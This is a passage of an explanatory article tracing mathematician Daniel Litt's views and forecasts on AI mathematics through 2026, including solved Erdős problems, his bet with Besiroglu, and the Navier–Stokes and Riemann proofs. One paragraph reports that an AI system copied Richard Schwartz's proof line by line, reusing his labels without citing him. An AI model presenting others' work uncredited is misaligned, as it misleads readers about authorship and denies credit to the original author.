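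GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68 problems, while a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. One was problem 126, which is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for any improvement on that bound. GPT-6 Astra proved that the number grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

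Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts, often with more money, and GPT-6 Astra solved three more. One was problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

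These extra attempts also show how much of the cost selective reporting can leave out. A company could truthfully announce that it had solved five important problems for less than $1,600, the total cost of the cheapest successful attempt at each. But all the attempts, including 172 completed but unsuccessful ones at 56 other conjectures, cost more than $220,000.

### Wide knowledge and shallow generalization

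Litt thinks we can infer less from a model's score than from the same score by a person. Someone who solves a hard problem in algebraic geometry has read only a small part of the subject and usually has to reason a long way from what they know, so their success is a good sign that they could solve other problems. A model has been trained on far more of the literature, which is more likely to include a result only a step or two from the answer. Litt calls getting from such a result to the answer shallow generalization. In his interview with Epoch AI, he said that a graduate student who knew as much algebraic geometry as the models do would be able to do a lot more reasoning.

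This affects how to read FrontierMath, an older Epoch AI benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. FrontierMath rates each problem separately for the background knowledge, creativity and execution it needs. If Litt is right, a high background rating means a problem is hard for most people, but not necessarily for a model. The answers are numbers or formulas that a computer can mark, so the score alone doesn't show how the model reached them.

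First Proof's referees could read the arguments, and in the second round they found examples of shallow generalization. Problem 2 resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. One followed his paper line by line in places and reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing him. The referees also noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, as one would expect if their knowledge were stronger than their reasoning. On problem 5, about random processes, however, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

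Litt later conceded that shallow generalization may be enough. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly write that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

One of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions shows how short such a missed argument can be. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n ≥ k points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points. (A tree is a connected graph with no loops.) The proof lists the points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the points linked to the first one. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders and each link has two ends, so a graph with m links gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!. If the graph lacks some tree with k points, an inductive argument shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which is the conjecture.

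Experts will need some time to decide how new this argument is. But people had worked on the conjecture for six decades and proved many special cases, so it did not stay open for lack of attention.

### Many problems or one

In May 2026 Litt argued that AI works across many problems, while people work deeply on one. That month, in a reply on X to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, he wrote that in his own work he mainly looks for the simplest case that mathematicians do not yet understand, and that solving problems comes second. Testing on a list of problems suits the way AI works, because someone else has already chosen the questions and a system can move on from any it can't solve.

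Litt sees potential value in using AI to try many problems. He told Epoch AI that trying even the most obvious approach to a question can take him several days, which he may not want to spend on something he is only idly curious about. With a model, that first try takes little of his time. He thought this could matter a great deal even if the model were worse than the median professional mathematician, because much progress comes from people working through examples and noticing something odd.

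On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems would need six years of full-time work.

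The division between breadth and depth is not strict, however. GPT-6 Astra spent 84 hours on one of its disproofs of Erdős problem 1. OpenAI's October release also included a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer it took far more than three hours of computing.

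## How his forecasts fared against the results of 2026

Litt has also forecast what AI would achieve in mathematics, giving dates and odds and once betting money. By the end of November 2026, most of these forecasts were out of date, nearly always because AI had improved faster than he expected.

### The bet with Tamay Besiroglu

On 9 March 2025 Litt started a thread on X mocking grand claims about AI. He wrote that when you want to smell a flower, AI will smell it for you, and "It'll be the flower too." Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models, joined the discussion and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview from August 2026, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI could write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt agreed to pay three times as much if it happened.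 The bet made sense for Litt only if he put the chance below 25%.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms. By March 2030, the best models had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The models would get no detailed guidance on the mathematics and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. Litt told Epoch AI that the $100,000 was an estimate of what it costs to get such a paper from a human mathematician. The ability also had to be repeatable, so one odd counterexample to a major conjecture would not be enough, though Litt allowed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably make repeatability unnecessary.

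In the same interview, published in January 2026, he said that he had probably moved towards his own side since making the bet, but also that 25% felt a little low. He ended at 25% or slightly more and admitted that the number rested mainly on "vibes". He also no longer thought the bet tested what he had wanted it to, which was whether models would be better than people at all mathematical research. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year and he had written one in his career, yet he still had the advantage over them in some areas.

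He changed his mind a few weeks later, just after AI systems had solved more of the First Proof problems than he had predicted. In his February essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He added that the mistake showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content, "which was largely cautious".

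### Mildly interesting conjectures and the unit distance problem

Litt had also forecast that AI might resolve mildly interesting conjectures within a year, or by about the end of 2026. In January he thought some recent examples arguably qualified, so the forecast might already have come true. He was less positive in February, when he complained about "vastly overhyped" results. He did not quite contradict himself, since an overhyped result can still be mildly interesting, but it's unclear whether he counted the forecast as fulfilled. This is hard to settle because his definition ideally requires that somebody has spent at least a few hours on the conjecture, and nobody keeps records of that.

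In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that removed the doubt. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of dots on a page can be exactly an inch apart. Nine dots spaced an inch apart give 8 pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. With many dots, a finer grid does better. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot in the middle is an inch from 12 others instead of 4, because going three steps across and four steps up also ends exactly an inch away (3² + 4² = 5²). In 1946 Erdős showed that a very careful choice of spacing does slightly better than the simple grid, and he conjectured that nobody could improve on it. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and, according to The Washington Post, raised the prize to $500 in 1995.

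An internal OpenAI model showed that Litt was wrong. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a grid in a higher-dimensional space, with special symmetries that put many pairs of points at the right distance, and then mapped it down to the plane. Litt helped check the proof and was one of nine mathematicians who wrote about it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

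Litt called the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". Experts had worked on the problem for decades, mostly trying to prove Erdős right, and OpenAI reported that no person had supplied the idea for the counterexample. The proof used existing mathematical tools, though nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who checked the proof, thinks the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

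Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case that experts had tried and missed, but guessed that such cases are "actually not that rare". In January he had seen mild evidence for the opposite view, but the new guess has held up much better. That summer Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra later found a short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees.

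The unit distance result was good enough for the *Annals*, but it did not win Besiroglu the bet. The problem comes from geometry, not number theory, and the repeatability condition ruled out winning with a single counterexample.

### Why he conceded early

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by its new model, Astra, on long-standing mathematical problems. The results solved what Litt called "pretty interesting open questions". In May he had known of only one interesting autonomous result. He conceded the bet within days, more than three years before the deadline.

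Litt told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the condition, "but I expect it will happen very soon." His concession was therefore another forecast, and a reasonable one. Ten results from one model are better evidence of repeatable ability than one counterexample, although they do not show that the model can write number theory papers at *Annals* level for $100,000 each.

Litt thinks he was right that the claims people were making in March 2025 were "dramatically overhyped at the time", though many have since come true. But he wrongly expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he says, their best work covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

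He also underestimated how fast the models would improve. In 2025 he concluded that they lacked other abilities, because they had wide knowledge but modest results. They acquired some of those abilities more easily than he expected, and their strengths made up for the lack of others.

This explains why the obstacle he had considered most important in January mattered less than he expected. He had told Epoch AI that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. But a mathematician may spend some of those six months discovering an intermediate result that a model learned in training, or trying one by one approaches that many copies of a model could try at once.

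### Two Millennium Prize problems

Litt also made bold forecasts in the January interview. He predicted that AI would solve no Millennium Prize problem autonomously in the next ten years. He expected at most one to be solved by anybody in that time, and he put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 15%. In the July 2025 post that Willison reprinted, he had answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI-generated proof of the hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

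The first of these problems to be solved concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had shown that this can happen. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

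Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how this happened. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. OpenAI says the agents had a solution to Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

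Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes how independent that work was. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from Claude and Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of this had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says OpenAI did not answer. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

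If OpenAI is right, Litt's ten-year forecast failed after eight months. OpenAI learned from the rumour that the problem might be within reach, which is useful information but not a mathematical idea. Litt wrote on 13 September, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), that AI systems were now "autonomously resolving major open questions", and he had also used the word "autonomously" in his forecast.

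On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2, whereas OpenAI's October result had ruled them out only above 7/8. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

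Litt had been roughly right about where a proof might come from. He had told Epoch AI that it should look like André Weil's proof of a similar statement about curves over finite fields, but that some of Weil's steps make no sense for the whole numbers. Alpöge's proof derives from a different argument about the same curves, by Stepanov, which bounds the number of points a curve can have. Stepanov constructs a function that has a repeated zero at every point he wants to count. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts as M zeros, there are at most D/M points.

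Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because recognizing them involves derivatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge describing how Claude got around this by replacing the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. To count primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, a length Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

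Alpöge supplied important ideas. He had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right analogous situation, after which, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore not autonomous and would not have won the bet, whose terms excluded detailed guidance.

The proof does count against Litt's 15%, which covered a proof by any means. It is not unusual for an event with a 15% chance to happen, but 15% spread evenly over ten years leaves only about 1.5% for the first year. Other forecasters did little better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz cautions that many people there do not keep their forecasts up to date. Litt does not seem to have commented publicly on the proof.

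### What he now asks of a result

By August, Litt was less concerned with whether AI could produce good mathematics than with what would happen to mathematics once it did. He gave a talk about this at a meeting of mathematicians in OpenAI's offices, after Bubeck asked him to describe a future everyone would like to avoid. In the written version, *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he imagines mathematical progress stalling even though AI has become better at mathematics than people. Litt says that this is not a prediction and that he is an optimist. But in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also said there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

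One of Litt's worries is duplicated work. Feige's conjecture says that the sum of n independent, non-negative random quantities, each averaging 1, is below n + 1 with a probability of at least 1/e, or about 37%. Three groups proved it almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and two disclosed that AI had found their proofs. OpenAI also replicated Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Litt argues that if several companies' models can solve a problem, another solution adds little beyond the cost of the computing and the news that existing models can do it.

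Some autonomous results also have what he calls a "last mile" flavour, because they finish a problem after other people have recently done the deep work. As long as universities give jobs and prestige to whoever finishes first, talking about unfinished work is risky, and so is even revealing that a model can solve a particular problem. Several colleagues have told him that they no longer discuss work in progress. He published this warning on 11 August, three weeks before OpenAI heard the rumours about the Millennium problems and launched its agents.

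The same rewards encourage people to produce papers that nobody reads. Anyone can ask Codex to choose a conjecture, resolve it and check the answer, and Litt says some people already produce several short papers a day this way. He compares it to playing a slot machine. The author learns nothing from such a paper and may not have read it. The forum MathOverflow also gets fewer questions and answers, and he attributes the decline since the beginning of 2025 largely to AI.

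Even a proof in Lean doesn't remove this worry. Litt expects models to become good at checking that a Lean statement means what it should, an issue Buzzard had raised over problem 124. But some Lean proofs already differ from the English proofs they are supposed to translate, in ways readers may not notice. Mathematicians could then trust the theorem but not the ideas in the paper.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt proposes that the profession aim to produce and understand good mathematics and to train good mathematicians. If the aim were only to prove theorems, he argues, a computer or a monkey could pursue it by applying the rules of logic to the standard axioms forever. Theorems stop being a measure of understanding when a machine can produce them without anybody understanding them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis makes a related point with the example of a theorem that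 was plainly true as soon as its author thought of it, where the hard part was neither stating nor proving it.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a good example of the gap Litt describes. Two weeks after OpenAI published its 166-page manuscript, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". Both accept that the proof is probably correct.

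De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Litt. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, so the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis does not qualify. This underrates what people can do with a theorem once they know it is true. In 1990, for example, Eric Bach showed that if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, the smallest number that is not a square modulo an odd prime p is below 2(log p)². Alpöge's proof covers that form, so Bach's bound is now a theorem whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. In Litt's terms, the hypothesis is a source. A proof that is unreadable in November may also become readable later. By 25 November a version of 76,000 lines had appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized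 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that it is correct.

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view and expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in mathematics. Litt's proposals are meant to work even if Yates is right. In January, Litt had listed what he had not yet seen from AI, including new definitions, good questions and theories. In September, he still thought models were arguably weaker than people at asking questions and building theories, but he advised universities not to reorganize around those weaknesses, because the models improve faster than universities can change.
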